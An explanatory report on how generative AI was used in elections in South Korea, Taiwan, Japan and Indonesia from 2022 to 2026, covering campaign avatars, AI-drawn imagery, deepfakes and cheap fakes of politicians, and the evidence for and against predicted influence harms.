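# Generative AI in East Asian Election Campaigns and What It Revealed About Influence Risks

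## The elections, the tools and the predicted harms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a prompt or from samples. Between 2022 and November 2026, it became an ordinary part of elections in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia. Parties used it openly for campaign art, avatars and chatbots. Other people used it to fake recordings of politicians, make money from clicks, or run influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway the public while hiding who is behind them. This report covers Indonesia's 2024 presidential race, although the country is in Southeast Asia, because the winner built much of his public image on an AI-drawn cartoon of himself, and few campaigns have used the technology so openly on such a large scale.

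Generative AI in these elections raises four questions: what people made with it, what voters saw, what they believed, and whether any of it changed a vote. There is less evidence on each question than on the one before. Fact-checkers can collect hundreds of fakes, but ballots don't record why people voted as they did.

### The votes

Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) faces the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China. China's government claims Taiwan as its own territory.

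| Date | Vote | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | South Korea, president | Whether the liberal Democratic Party kept the presidency or the conservative People Power Party took it |
| 13 January 2024 | Taiwan, president and legislature | The presidency, control of the legislature and the island's line on China |
| 14 February 2024 | Indonesia, president and legislature | Who would succeed President Joko Widodo, and all 580 seats in the House |
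| 10 April 2024 | South Korea, National Assembly | All 300 seats, in what amounted to a referendum on President Yoon Suk Yeol |
| 7 July 2024 | Tokyo, governor | Control of a city of 13.5 million people, and a test for the national ruling party |
| 27 November 2024 | Indonesia, regional | Governors, regents and mayors in 545 regions, all on one day for the first time |
| 3 June 2025 | South Korea, president | Who would replace Yoon after his martial law decree and impeachment |
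| 20 July 2025 | Japan, upper house | 125 of 248 seats, and the ruling coalition's majority |
| 26 July and 23 August 2025 | Taiwan, recall votes | The seats of 31 KMT legislators, and with them the opposition's hold on the legislature |
| 8 February 2026 | Japan, lower house | All 465 seats, in a snap vote that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called while leading a minority government |
| 3 June 2026 | South Korea, local | 16 mayors and governors, in the first nationwide vote under President Lee Jae Myung |
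| 28 November 2026 | Taiwan, local | 22 mayors and magistrates, and the parties' standing before the 2028 presidential race |

The closer an election was, the fewer voters a fake would have had to move to change the result. The tightest national race was South Korea's 2022 presidential election, in which Yoon beat Lee by 48.56 to 47.83 per cent. It was the closest presidential result in the country's history, according to Philippine News Agency's *Yoon elected S. Korea president after remarkably close race*. Later Korean contests were less close. The Democratic Party took 175 Assembly seats to its rival's 108 in 2024, according to CSIS's *South Korea's 2024 General Election* (2024), and Lee won the presidency by about eight points in 2025, according to International IDEA's *Former opposition leader Lee Jae-myung wins snap presidential election* (2025). The Korea Times (2026) reported that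 Lee's party won 12 of the 16 top local posts in June 2026 but lost Seoul.

In Taiwan, Lai Ching-te of the DPP won the presidency in January 2024 with 40.05 per cent in a three-way race. The DPP lost its legislative majority on the same day, according to International IDEA's *Lai Ching-te elected as Taiwan's president* (2024). The recall votes of 2025 were an attempt to reverse the legislative result, but all of them failed. RAND's *Taiwan's Risky No-Holds-Barred Politics* (2025) notes that nine of the KMT incumbents who faced the July votes gained support compared with 2024. In the local elections of November 2026, the KMT won 11 posts, the DPP won 10 and an independent won one. Two of those races were close enough for court recounts, with gaps of 357 votes in Hualien and 173 in Yunlin, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *Taiwan's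 opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that China figured less in that campaign than in a presidential one, though Beijing had imposed sanctions on the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei.

Incumbents in Japan both won and lost. Yuriko Koike was re-elected governor of Tokyo with 42.8 per cent of the vote (BBC, *After Covid and Olympics, Tokyo's first female governor wins third term*), against what the Associated Press (2024) called a record 55 challengers. A year later, the national ruling coalition won 47 of the 50 upper-house seats it needed to keep its majority (International IDEA, *Ruling party loses majority in upper house election*, 2025). Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party then won two-thirds of the lower house, with 315 seats (official figures in AFP, *Japan election results confirm super-majority for Takaichi's party*, 2026). Indonesia's presidential race was the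 most lopsided of all, with Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister, taking 58.59 per cent against 24.95 and 16.47 for the two other candidates.

### How the tools work

Text generation tools use large language models. Engineers train a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of writing until it predicts the next word fragment well. Given a prompt, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Further training on examples and human ratings makes the output follow instructions, so a user can ask for fifty complaints about the price of rice, each in a different tone.

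In early 2024 the basic version of ChatGPT was free. Output from OpenAI's cheaper model cost about $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments), enough for several thousand short posts. A person still had to open the accounts, publish the text and deal with replies. By 2026 the leading models could do much of this work as agents, programs that search the web, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps.

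A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The model is trained on thousands of hours of speech from many people and learns to represent the words separately from the sound of the speaker. One component converts a sample of the target's voice into a list of numbers representing pitch, timbre and accent. Another combines those numbers with a typed script to produce the audio. Alternatively, an actor speaks the lines, and the software replaces the timbre but keeps the timing and emotion. Politicians are easy to clone because hours of clear recordings of their speech are online.

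In early 2024, ElevenLabs, a commercial service, offered voice cloning from about a minute of audio for $5 a month. By 2026, a few seconds of speech was enough, free software could clone a voice on a home computer, and cloned voices could be used in live conversation. Audio also gives listeners less to check than video does, and the poor sound quality of a phone line or a supposedly leaked recording hides flaws.

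Face replacement puts one person's face on another person's moving head. The classic method trains a network to compress pictures of two people, A and B, into a shared code for expression, pose and lighting. It also trains two decoders, one that redraws A from the code and one that redraws B. If the operator feeds in footage of A but uses B's decoder, B appears to make A's expressions. This method needed hundreds of pictures and often days of computing, but by 2023 free programs could do a rougher job from a single photograph. Lip-syncing, a related technique, redraws only the mouth in genuine footage to fit a new soundtrack.

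In early 2024, the visible flaws in fake videos were usually around the mouth and jaw, or appeared when the head turned. The Japan Times described one such video in November 2023, in which Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, seemed to promote cryptocurrency. Her mouth was blurry and her voice was unfamiliar. By 2026, software could animate a person's whole upper body as they talked, using only one photograph, and looking for visible flaws had become a poor way to detect fakes.

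Text-to-video software generates the entire scene. In training, engineers add random noise to millions of captioned clips, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. It processes the frames together so that a jacket, for example, stays the same colour throughout. Still-image generators work in much the same way and were already good and cheap in early 2024. Midjourney, the American service used to make Prabowo's cartoon, started at $10 a month.

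Video generation lagged well behind the other tools. In early 2024, the publicly available tools cost around $15 a month and produced silent clips a few seconds long, in which faces tended to distort. OpenAI unveiled Sora, a far better model, on 15 February 2024, the day after Indonesia voted, but did not release it to the public until December. Google's Veo 3, which added matching speech and sound to eight-second clips, came out in May 2025, two weeks before South Korea's presidential election. By 2026, a consumer subscription of about $20 a month included clips of that quality, and a user could join several into a fake street interview or news report. Many of the predictions centred on the elections of early 2024, which took place before convincing text-to-video tools were on sale and so tested voice clones, face replacement, still images and text.

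### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, through ordinary editing, cropping or false captions. Examples include a speech slowed down so that the speaker sounds drunk, and footage of an old riot posted as if it happened this morning.

Calling a video AI-made or a deepfake doesn't settle whether anyone meant to deceive. A politician from Indonesia's Golkar party posted a deepfake of former president Suharto speaking, but Indonesians knew that Suharto had died in 2008. Prabowo's cartoon was AI-made but not a deepfake, because nobody could mistake it for a recording. A realistic AI video of an invented voter also falls outside the definition because it depicts no real person, though it can be just as misleading.

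A law against deepfakes does not cover a genuine clip with a false caption, and detection software that looks for traces of synthesis will find none in it. Cheap fakes like this cost nothing to make and were common long before 2022, so blaming a harm on generative AI requires showing that the AI did something that simple editing and a false caption could not.

### Five predicted harms

Forecasts from 2023 and early 2024 often grouped several dangers under the word "disinformation". They can be separated into five claims, each of which an observer could check.

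One prediction was that someone would release a deepfake in the last days of a campaign, too late for an effective rebuttal, and change who won. RSIS's *AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argued that AI "can shape the outcomes of these elections". It treated the robocall that imitated President Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024 as a warning to democracies.

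Simple arithmetic can test the claim that a fake decided an election. Let *m* be the winner's margin as a share of all votes, *e* the share of voters who saw the fake, and *p* the net share of those viewers whom it moved from the runner-up to the winner. Each switch takes a vote from the runner-up and adds one to the winner, which changes the margin by two votes, so the fake decided the result only if 2 × *e* × *p* is larger than *m*. In South Korea in 2022, *m* was 0.73 per cent. If one voter in ten had seen a given fake, it would have had to switch a net share of more than 3.65 per cent of them to decide the result.

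In Indonesia, a candidate needs more than half the vote to avoid a second round, and Prabowo cleared that threshold by 8.59 points. A fake that reached a tenth of voters would have had to win him the votes of about 86 per cent of them to account for his outright victory. In Yunlin, by contrast, 87 switched votes would reverse the provisional result. Many small factors, including the weather, could have decided a race that close, so the narrow margin alone is not evidence that a fake did.

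Evidence that a late fake changed an election result would include a known release date in the final days, a measure of whether and how often voters saw it (which view counts do not provide), and a shift among those who saw it that did not occur among similar people who had not. Low exposure, a correction that reached voters in time, or a winning margin larger than the fake could plausibly have shifted would be evidence against the claim.

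One prediction was that foreign states would use generative AI to produce far more propaganda, in better local language, and reach more people with it. In January 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford argued that language models would make propaganda cheaper and harder to spot, because investigators often find networks by looking for copied text. By that November, The Japan Times was describing a new wave of disinformation heading from China to Taiwan ahead of the January 2024 election.

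China had already run influence operations for years, so finding one proves little about whether AI increased their output and reach. Supporting that claim requires evidence and reasoning that tie the operation to an operator, and proof that the operator used AI, for instance from an AI company's account records. The operation must also have produced more than earlier ones and reached real users. If output grew but the accounts mostly talked to one another, the claim would hold for production but not for reach. If operations stayed the same size and used AI only for translation, that would be evidence against both parts of the claim.

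One predicted harm was the tailored persuasion of individual voters. Software could use data or a chat to fit a message to one voter's age, fears and habits, and so persuade that voter more than a general message would. A month before Indonesia's vote, Sebastian and Pratama (2024) wrote of the "harmful tailoring of information" in *Social Media and the 2024 Indonesian Presidential Election*. They reported that "buzzers", people paid to push a client's line on social media, were already using language models to add emotional appeals and misleading facts to their stories. In *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election*, Lamb, Potkin and Teresia (2024) found that candidates in Indonesia, which had 205 million voters, were using AI tools to build chatbots and target voters.

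Two conditions must hold for personalised messages to have given campaigns extra persuasive power. Campaigns must have sent different messages to different individuals, which advertising records or chatbot logs could establish. Those messages must also have a larger persuasion effect (the change in a voter's attitude or choice compared with not seeing the message) than the best single message sent to everyone, which randomised experiments can measure. A chatbot that only answers questions about a manifesto is weak evidence of personalised persuasion at most. Sebastian and Pratama estimate that about 30 per cent of Indonesians are vulnerable to identity politics because of low digital literacy, but this is an estimate of how many people might be open to manipulation, not of how many were manipulated.

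In 2018 the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. This tactic doesn't require a deepfake, only that the public knows deepfakes exist. RSIS raised a similar concern when it complained that Indonesia's General Elections Commission (KPU) had left voters to separate fact from fakery on their own.

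The clearest support for this prediction would be a politician who claims that a genuine recording was made with AI and keeps voters they would have lost with a plain denial. The comparison with a plain denial is essential because politicians also denied awkward recordings before 2022. If journalists quickly refute such claims and voters don't believe them, that would be evidence against the prediction. A case is not evidence either way if nobody can establish whether the recording is genuine, however suspicious the denial looks.

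The broadest prediction is that widespread fakes will make people lose trust in elections, whether or not they believe any particular clip. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because they might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments.

This is also the hardest of the five harms to attribute to AI. Surveys asking the same question about the fairness of the count before and after an election would have to show that trust fell, and that it fell more among people who had encountered AI fakes than among similar people who had not. Steady trust would count against the claim, as would a fall only among supporters of the losing side, who commonly trust the result less. Trust can also fall for other reasons. Sebastian and Pratama described a general decline of trust in formal institutions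 that was already under way in Indonesia, and in South Korea Yoon sent troops into the offices of the National Election Commission (NEC), which runs the country's elections, during his martial law of December 2024. Turnout rose in South Korea in 2025 and in Japan's upper-house election that July, but it is a poor substitute for a survey because people who distrust a system may still vote in large numbers when they think the result matters a great deal.

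## What parties and candidates made openly

Campaigns published some of the best-known synthetic material of these elections under their own names, whereas forecasts in 2023 and early 2024 had mostly been about fakes from opponents, foreign states and anonymous accounts. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Fact-checkers and journalists had prepared for deceptive deepfakes of candidates, but saw few of them compared with flattering, joking and plainly artificial uses of AI.

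### AI Yoon

In December 2021 the presidential campaign of Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor new to politics, released a short video in which an avatar that looked and sounded like him introduced itself as "AI Yoon Suk-yeol". From 1 January 2022, voters could send the avatar questions through a website called Wiki Yoon.

The Wall Street Journal's *These Campaigns Hope ‘Deepfake’ Candidates Help Get Out the Vote* (2022) describes how the campaign built its deepfake of Yoon. He spent two days in a studio reading about 3,000 sentences in front of a green screen while a camera recorded his blinks, lip movements and expressions. The sessions produced 20 hours of audio and video, according to AFP's *Deepfake democracy* (2022). DeepBrain AI, a company in Seoul, used the recordings to make software that turned a typed script into a video of Yoon speaking it. The deepfake spoke evenly, like a newsreader,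 and couldn't laugh, producing only a flat sound when someone typed "ha ha".

People wrote everything AI Yoon said. Baik Kyeong-hoon and two colleagues, all in their twenties and thirties, picked a voter's question and drafted an answer, which took between half an hour and half a day. Lee Jun-seok, the party's 36-year-old leader, screened the answers, according to Dongwoo Kim, writing for the Korea Economic Institute. With a chatbot, a language model composes the reply, usually within seconds and before anyone on the campaign has read it. AI Yoon's software supplied only the face and the voice, so it could not invent a policy or be talked into an insult, but it also could not hold a conversation with voters. Tens of thousands of people sent questions, and by the week of the vote the campaign had published a little over 80 clips.

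The first clips gave solemn answers about policy and flopped, so the team switched to jokes. When asked whether he would save President Moon Jae-in or the rival candidate, Lee Jae-myung, from drowning, AI Yoon wished them both luck from a long way off. In response to claims that Yoon had accepted gifts of fruit from a construction company while he was a senior prosecutor, the avatar said, "I am not beholden to persimmons and melons." The campaign later had to acknowledge that Yoon had accepted some gifts.

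AFP reported that Wiki Yoon drew seven million visits. Close to election day, the campaign also texted clips with regional messages to party supporters. DeepBrain AI's *Yoon Seok-yeol's Innovative Presidential Campaign Strategy* puts the number of personalised videos at 580,000, but this is a vendor's figure from its marketing. If the figure is roughly right, this was an early case of tailored campaigning on a large scale. However, mentioning a viewer's town is very different from building a video around the viewer's fears, and the company gives no evidence that the personalised videos worked better than a single video would have.

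By February Yoon had pulled ahead of Lee among voters in their twenties. Lee Seong-yoon, a 23-year-old student who planned to vote for Yoon, told The Wall Street Journal that he had at first mistaken the avatar for the real candidate and had come to find it more likeable than him. It's hard to credit the avatar with the wider shift, though. In the broadcasters' exit poll, about 59 per cent of men under 30 backed Yoon, while 58 per cent of women under 30 backed Lee, even though both groups could watch the same clips. Yoon had also courted young men with attacks on feminism, and young people were angry with the government about house prices. Nobody can rule out that the avatar decided a race with a margin of 0.73 points, but the same is true of dozens of other factors.

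The Democratic Party first called AI Yoon fraudulent and a threat to democracy. It then launched "AI Jae-ming", an avatar of Lee that presented 226 local pledges. The party argued that its avatar repeated things Lee had really said, while Yoon's said things he had not said and hid his flaws. One such flaw was his habit of swinging his head from side to side as he talked, which the public mocked and the software could not reproduce. On 11 January 2022 the NEC allowed such avatars on condition that every clip was marked to show that the speaker was not the real candidate.

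AI Yoon, an avatar that Yoon had authorised for his own campaign, was later used to fake his support for other candidates. The day before the local elections of 1 June 2022, the Democratic Party's interim leader, Park Ji-hyun, protested about a video in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to endorse the People Power Party's candidate for head of Namhae County. The law requires a president to stay neutral in elections. Park argued that Yoon could face impeachment if he had allowed the video, and that if he had not, the candidate had broken the law against false statements of identity (Na, in *Jihyun Park*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that several candidates had used the avatar in this way, and that the NEC could do little because the election law set no penalty.

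### Prabowo's cartoon

Prabowo Subianto's campaign used Midjourney to draw the 72-year-old defence minister as a chubby-cheeked, doe-eyed cartoon who made finger hearts and cradled his cat, Bobby. The cartoon appeared on social media, billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, and the catchphrase was *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. Prabowo had already lost two presidential elections as a fiery nationalist. Columbia Political Review's *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto’s Presidential Campaign* (2024) notes that critics accuse the former special forces commander of human rights abuses under the dictator Suharto, including a part in the abduction of pro-democracy activists, and that he has never stood trial for the alleged abuses.

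Five days before the vote, Lamb and colleagues reported that TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo had some 19 billion views, or roughly 93 for each Indonesian voter. Prabowo was a huge subject on TikTok, but the figure doesn't show how many voters saw his cartoon avatar, or how often, because it counts views rather than people and includes posts without the avatar.

Some voters did give the image as their reason. Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta, told the same reporters that Prabowo being *gemoy* was "the main reason" she would vote for him. Tapsell's *The great rebrand* cites better evidence, from surveys taken a month before the election. About 60 per cent of Indonesians had heard of the *gemoy* campaign, and more than 70 per cent of those liked it or liked it very much, so at least 42 per cent of the country knew of the campaign and approved of it. Support for Prabowo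 also rose with TikTok use, from 57 per cent among weekly users to 61.6 per cent among daily users. It was 48 per cent among people who watched conventional television and 40 per cent among daily users of X.

These figures are good evidence that the campaign reached people and that they enjoyed it, but weak evidence that it changed their votes. TikTok's daily users are younger than television's audience, and young Indonesians may have preferred Prabowo for other reasons. People who already meant to vote for him were also more likely to enjoy his cartoon. The 61.6 per cent is only three points above the 58.59 per cent he won nationwide, although the comparison is rough because some people were still undecided a month before the vote. Columbia Political Review, a student magazine, puts his support at more than 60 per cent among Generation Z but only 42 per cent among millennials. If those figures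 are right, an online campaign aimed at the young did not persuade a large part of its audience.

Tapsell thinks the rebrand mattered but still calls the backing of President Joko Widodo, whose approval rating was around 80 per cent, the most important factor. Prabowo's popularity climbed steeply after Widodo's son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, became his running mate in October 2023. The *gemoy* campaign was taking off in the same weeks, so either it or Gibran's candidacy could have caused the rise. Widodo's support also gave the campaign access to the network of influencers and buzzers that had promoted the president for years. Prabowo may also have spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals.

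The size of Prabowo's win also weakens the claim. He finished 8.59 points above the threshold for winning in the first round, and about half of Indonesia's voters were under 40. For the cartoon to have produced that whole margin through those voters alone, it would have had to raise his support among them by about 17 points, on top of any gains from Widodo, the money and two earlier campaigns.

Midjourney made it cheap and quick to produce the cuddly general in many poses, but an illustrator could have drawn him, and people danced the *gemoy* dance without software. Rezwan's *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election* describes a view among some young Indonesians that generative AI threatens artists' livelihoods and makes a campaign look as if it couldn't afford to pay people. The image may have appealed to young voters despite the campaign's use of AI to make it.

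### Campaign software and a dead president

Indonesian campaigns used much of their AI behind the scenes, for speeches, slogans and social media analysis. Nine senior campaign staff described their tools to Reuters. Many of these tools ran on OpenAI's models, and the coordinator of Prabowo's digital team said the campaign's platform did too. *AI in Context* (Duffy, 2024) compares these accounts with the companies' rules. Midjourney barred users from generating images for political campaigns. In January 2024, OpenAI had announced that it would not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying, because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. When asked about Indonesia, OpenAI said an initial review had found "no evidence" that its tools were used in the election.

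One consultant built an app on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and sold its services to 700 legislative candidates. The app combined demographic data with material from news sites and social media, then generated speeches, slogans and posts for a particular constituency. The consultant said the app supported "the decision-making process of candidates" and did not create campaigns, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the app writes campaign speeches. The app tailored material to a constituency, as a local leaflet does, and nothing in the description shows it tailoring messages to individual voters, which was the harm forecasters had in mind.

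Prabowo's opponents used the technology too. Anies Baswedan's campaign had a WhatsApp chatbot, also running on an OpenAI model, that answered questions about his policies, and Ganjar Pranowo's party had its own chatbot. Prabowo's side caused more anger with a television advert full of AI-generated children. Indonesian rules bar real children from political campaigns. After watchdog groups objected, Budisatrio Djiwandono, a spokesman for Prabowo's party, praised the technology and conceded that the party could "understand if some people mistook" the children for real ones.

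The most disputed item was a three-minute video from Golkar, a large party that once served as Suharto's political machine and was now backing Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law. In it, a stern figure with Suharto's cloned face and voice says, "I am Suharto, the second president of Indonesia," and addresses voters about the coming election. Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, first shared the video on X. Chen reports in *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* that it drew more than 4.7 million views there and spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Aksa described it as a reminder of how much each vote counts, and wrote that Golkar was proud of Suharto's successes.

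Some critics objected to any use of a dead man's face for propaganda, but few thought viewers would believe Suharto was alive. Anton Pratama, a retired officer who had grown up under the dictatorship, feared that Suharto and his ideology were becoming popular again. Golkar's share of the legislative vote rose from 12.3 per cent in 2019 to 15.3 per cent in 2024. But by then the party was allied to the presidential frontrunner, whose running mate came from the president's family, so on this evidence little of the rise can be attributed to the video.

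### AI Anno and Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in July 2024. His avatar, AI Anno, could take voters' questions at any hour, through a YouTube livestream or by phone. The software looked up the relevant parts of Anno's manifesto, and a language model wrote an answer that a synthetic voice read aloud. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that AI Anno answered 8,600 questions during the campaign and calls it perhaps the most effective use of campaign avatars anywhere. Anno's team could not review each answer in advance, as Yoon's team could, so it relied on the manifesto text and automatic checks to keep the model from making up policies.

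The other half of the project gathered voters' views for the candidate, which Anno called "broad listening". His team collected comments about Tokyo and his platform from social media and ran them through Talk to the City, an open-source program. A language model first splits each comment into separate points, so that a complaint about nurseries and buses becomes two items. The program then converts each point into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar points get similar numbers. It groups similar points together, and a language model writes a title and summary for each group. A candidate can then read a map of a few dozen themes instead of thousands of posts. Volunteers also proposed changes to the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers normally revise code together, and the team adopted some of these changes during the campaign.

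The map shows the kinds of opinion held by people who comment online. It does not reliably show how common each opinion is in Tokyo, because the commenters are self-selected and a few busy accounts can make a group look larger. Summaries can also obscure a minority's point by grouping it under a larger theme.

Anno came fifth of 56 candidates with about 154,600 votes, or 2.3 per cent. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* ties that placing to the avatar, but the link is weak. Even if each of the 8,600 questions had come from a different voter and all of those voters had chosen Anno, they would have made up less than 6 per cent of his total. Most of the benefit probably came from the many more people who watched the stream or read about it, and from press coverage of the novelty, which an unknown independent would not otherwise have had.

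In May 2025 Anno founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"). It won 2.6 per cent of the proportional vote in the upper-house election that July, which gave Anno a seat and the party legal recognition. In the lower-house election of February 2026 it won 11 of the 465 seats. By then it also stood out for opposing the cut in consumption tax that nearly all its rivals were promising, so voters who opposed the cut had few other parties to choose from. The results show that a party can build an identity around software and win seats in two national elections, but not how much of its support came from its tools rather than its policies.

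### South Korea and Taiwan in 2026

South Korea had earlier permitted AI Yoon, but for the local elections of 3 June 2026 the law banned realistic AI-generated campaign material from 5 March onwards and required a label before that date. In April the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, reminded candidates that AI campaigning was now illegal even if labelled (Asia Economy's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026)). The open use of AI moved to organisations outside the parties. Digital Today (2026) reported that the broadcaster SBS planned to have OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write live commentary on the vote count, and that it offered a chatbot that explained candidates' pledges.

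In February, before the ban took effect, Park Seong-jin, a candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a video styled as a news bulletin on social media. An anchor announced that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The anchor's face and voice were AI-generated, and the story was false. The NEC filed a complaint on 9 February, and Park withdrew two weeks later. Although the clip was a hoax, it counts as open campaign material in its authorship because Park made no secret of posting it to promote himself.

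Taiwan's parties had more freedom. On 7 August 2026 the KMT presented five new spokespeople for the November local elections: four city councillors and an AI character named Cheng Hsiao-wun. 陳 (2026) called her the first AI spokesperson of any Taiwanese party in *國內政黨首位AI發言人亮相！ 迎戰年底大選藍營推出「鄭小文」*. Her name differs by one character from that of the party's chair, Cheng Li-wun, and local media noticed that their faces are also similar. In her introductory video, the character says that an AI spokesperson can take on many appearances and asks the public to look out for the KMT's official one. The party's chief spokesperson, Liu Tsai-wei, presented the new team as a way to answer rumours and smears quickly, according to 王 (2026) in *備戰九合一選戰 國民黨打造ＡＩ發言人鄭小文*.

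The character later commented in short videos on cash handouts, the defence budget and food safety, according to *从助选到介选 AI如何改变选战？* (2026), a long article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The article also covers a studio run by Wei Chun-yu, former head of the KMT's new media department. The studio made AI-animated satire supporting Taipei's KMT mayor, which the party had not commissioned. Wei estimated that the same animation would have cost ten times as much without AI. A year earlier the studio still had to draw some scenes by hand. Chuang Po-chung, a journalism professor, told the newspaper that 2026 was the first year of real AI electioneering in Taiwan, because the tools had been too immature in 2024.

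### When disclosed material misleads

Viewers could tell without a label that the Prabowo cartoon was a cartoon, but Tapsell considers this beside the point. He calls the campaign "toxic positivity," meaning relentless good cheer that makes a candidate likeable, treats criticism as spite and leaves voters knowing less about him. Prabowo avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might have asked about his past, and he was the only candidate who did not answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. When a televised debate grew heated, he broke into his dance. Fact-checkers had prepared for false claims, but the cartoon made hardly any claims they could check.

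Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his team had deliberately made a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph. He added that people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real. The researchers call this kind of flattering, obviously artificial image a "soft fake". Makers of soft fakes liked them partly because they carried less legal and reputational risk than forgeries.

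The campaigns replied that they were giving voters something better than what came before. "Today's voters are tired of elections which are based around attacks and accusations," said a Prabowo official, who called the *gemoy* style an oasis. The claim had some basis, since Indonesia's two previous presidential races had been bitter. Baik made a similar case for AI Yoon, which was meant to show "the human side" of a man who looked stern on television. Politicians have long hired photographers and speechwriters for the same purpose.

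That reply is strongest for the cartoon. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reserves the word deception for uses that are meant to mislead, impersonate or hide key information, and a drawing of Prabowo with his cat doesn't impersonate anyone. He could have left the same things out of his campaign with a human illustrator, and no rule about AI would have made him sit for an interview. AI made the evasion cheaper and more charming. How far the image misled voters like Putri depends on whether they knew about his military record and discounted it or had never heard of it, and they could have liked the cartoon in either case.

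The reply is weaker when a synthetic person makes a claim. The joke about persimmons and melons dismissed a partly true accusation, and the mark in the corner identifying the speaker as an avatar did not correct that. The Suharto video gave a party an endorsement from someone who could not refuse, and the Namhae video did the same with a sitting president. Labels also fail when people miss them. The student who mistook AI Yoon for the real man was watching an official campaign production, and Samuel Moifilit, a youth activist from Papua, told Rezwan that only friends interested in AI could tell generated content from ordinary content.

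A label may disclose the wrong thing even if everyone reads it. Adrian Rauchfleisch, a communication researcher at National Taiwan University, told Lianhe Zaobao about a British chatbot experiment he had worked on. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI did not noticeably weaken its power to persuade them, but telling them that the conversation was meant to change their views halved the effect. Rauchfleisch warned that people in an experiment have to listen, while real voters can avoid the other side's chatbot, and a chat about policy is not the same as a cartoon on a billboard. Still, the labels that South Korea required in 2022 disclosed only that the man on the screen was artificial, not that three young staff members had written his lines to win votes.

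## Faked recordings of politicians

Yoon and Prabowo let their own campaigns use their likenesses. Other people made fake recordings of politicians without their consent. Fact-checkers exposed some of these fakes quickly, argued over others for months and never settled at least one. How quickly they exposed a fake depended less on its quality than on whether they had genuine material to compare it with.

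### Fakes with an original

In November 2023 two Taiwanese opposition parties, the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), were negotiating a joint presidential ticket but could not agree whether the KMT's Hou Yu-ih or the TPP's Ko Wen-je should head it. An obscure YouTube account then posted a video in which their DPP opponent, Lai Ching-te, appeared to endorse the alliance. He seemed to say that the two parties "do represent the mainstream view of Taiwanese people" and that Hou and Ko would make the right team in either order.

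Li's *Seeing is not believing* describes how the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked the video. Its checkers found the original footage, filmed on 16 November, eight weeks before the vote, in which Lai said that the parties did not represent the mainstream and that the pair would not make a good combination. The forger had cut the footage to reverse his meaning, and Lai's lips no longer matched the words. The voice was close to his but lower, and it sounded slightly artificial. Experts told the Center that someone could have made or altered it with AI. The video was a cheap fake with a possible deepfake soundtrack, and the original footage was enough to disprove it.

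A month before the vote, TikTok users were sharing a video altered with software to show China's leader, Xi Jinping, urging the Taiwanese to "cherish the right to vote". One of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi and had tagged the clip as an insult to him. Other users added text that turned the joke into a false endorsement of the KMT's and the TPP's candidates. The Center traced the images to 2018 news footage in which Xi talked mainly about talent and innovation and did not mention Taiwan. A comparison of the two versions showed a thin line across his forehead and altered edges around his face.

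South Korea's best-known fake of 2024 also began as satire and lost its label as it spread. In a 46-second video, President Yoon seemed to confess, "I, Yoon Suk-yeol, have been enforcing laws that harass our nation," and to say that he had ruined the country by clinging to an ideology. *Police probe satirical edited video featuring President Yoon* cites local media reports that the video was first posted on TikTok and Instagram in November 2023. It became a national story the following February, about seven weeks before the National Assembly election. South China Morning Post's *South Korea's Yoon accused of using 'fake news' crackdown to gag dissent* reports that the anonymous creator had called the confession "fictionalised", but that people who reposted it often dropped that word. The title of a slightly longer copy that appeared on TikTok on 22 February, "President Yoon's Confession of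 Conscience Speech", did not mention that it was fictional, according to Lead Stories' *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol Did NOT Make 'Confession Of Conscience'* (2024).

Police asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which regulates online content, to remove the video. Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* dates the request to 21 February, and The Korea Times dates it to 22 February. The commission agreed unanimously on 23 February. The clip had by then been online for about three months, so the quick response to the police request is little indication of how many people had already watched it.

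The video's creator spliced it together from a speech that Yoon gave on television in February 2022 (The Nation Thailand, *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral*), though Korean media at first called it a deepfake. Ordinary editing software from ten years earlier could have produced it. Police nevertheless applied the election law's new clause on deepfakes after Yoon's party complained that the video defamed him, according to Open Net Korea (2024), a civil-liberties group that objected to the investigation. Any tally of AI fakes in the 2024 campaign that includes this video, its most famous entry, is therefore wrong.

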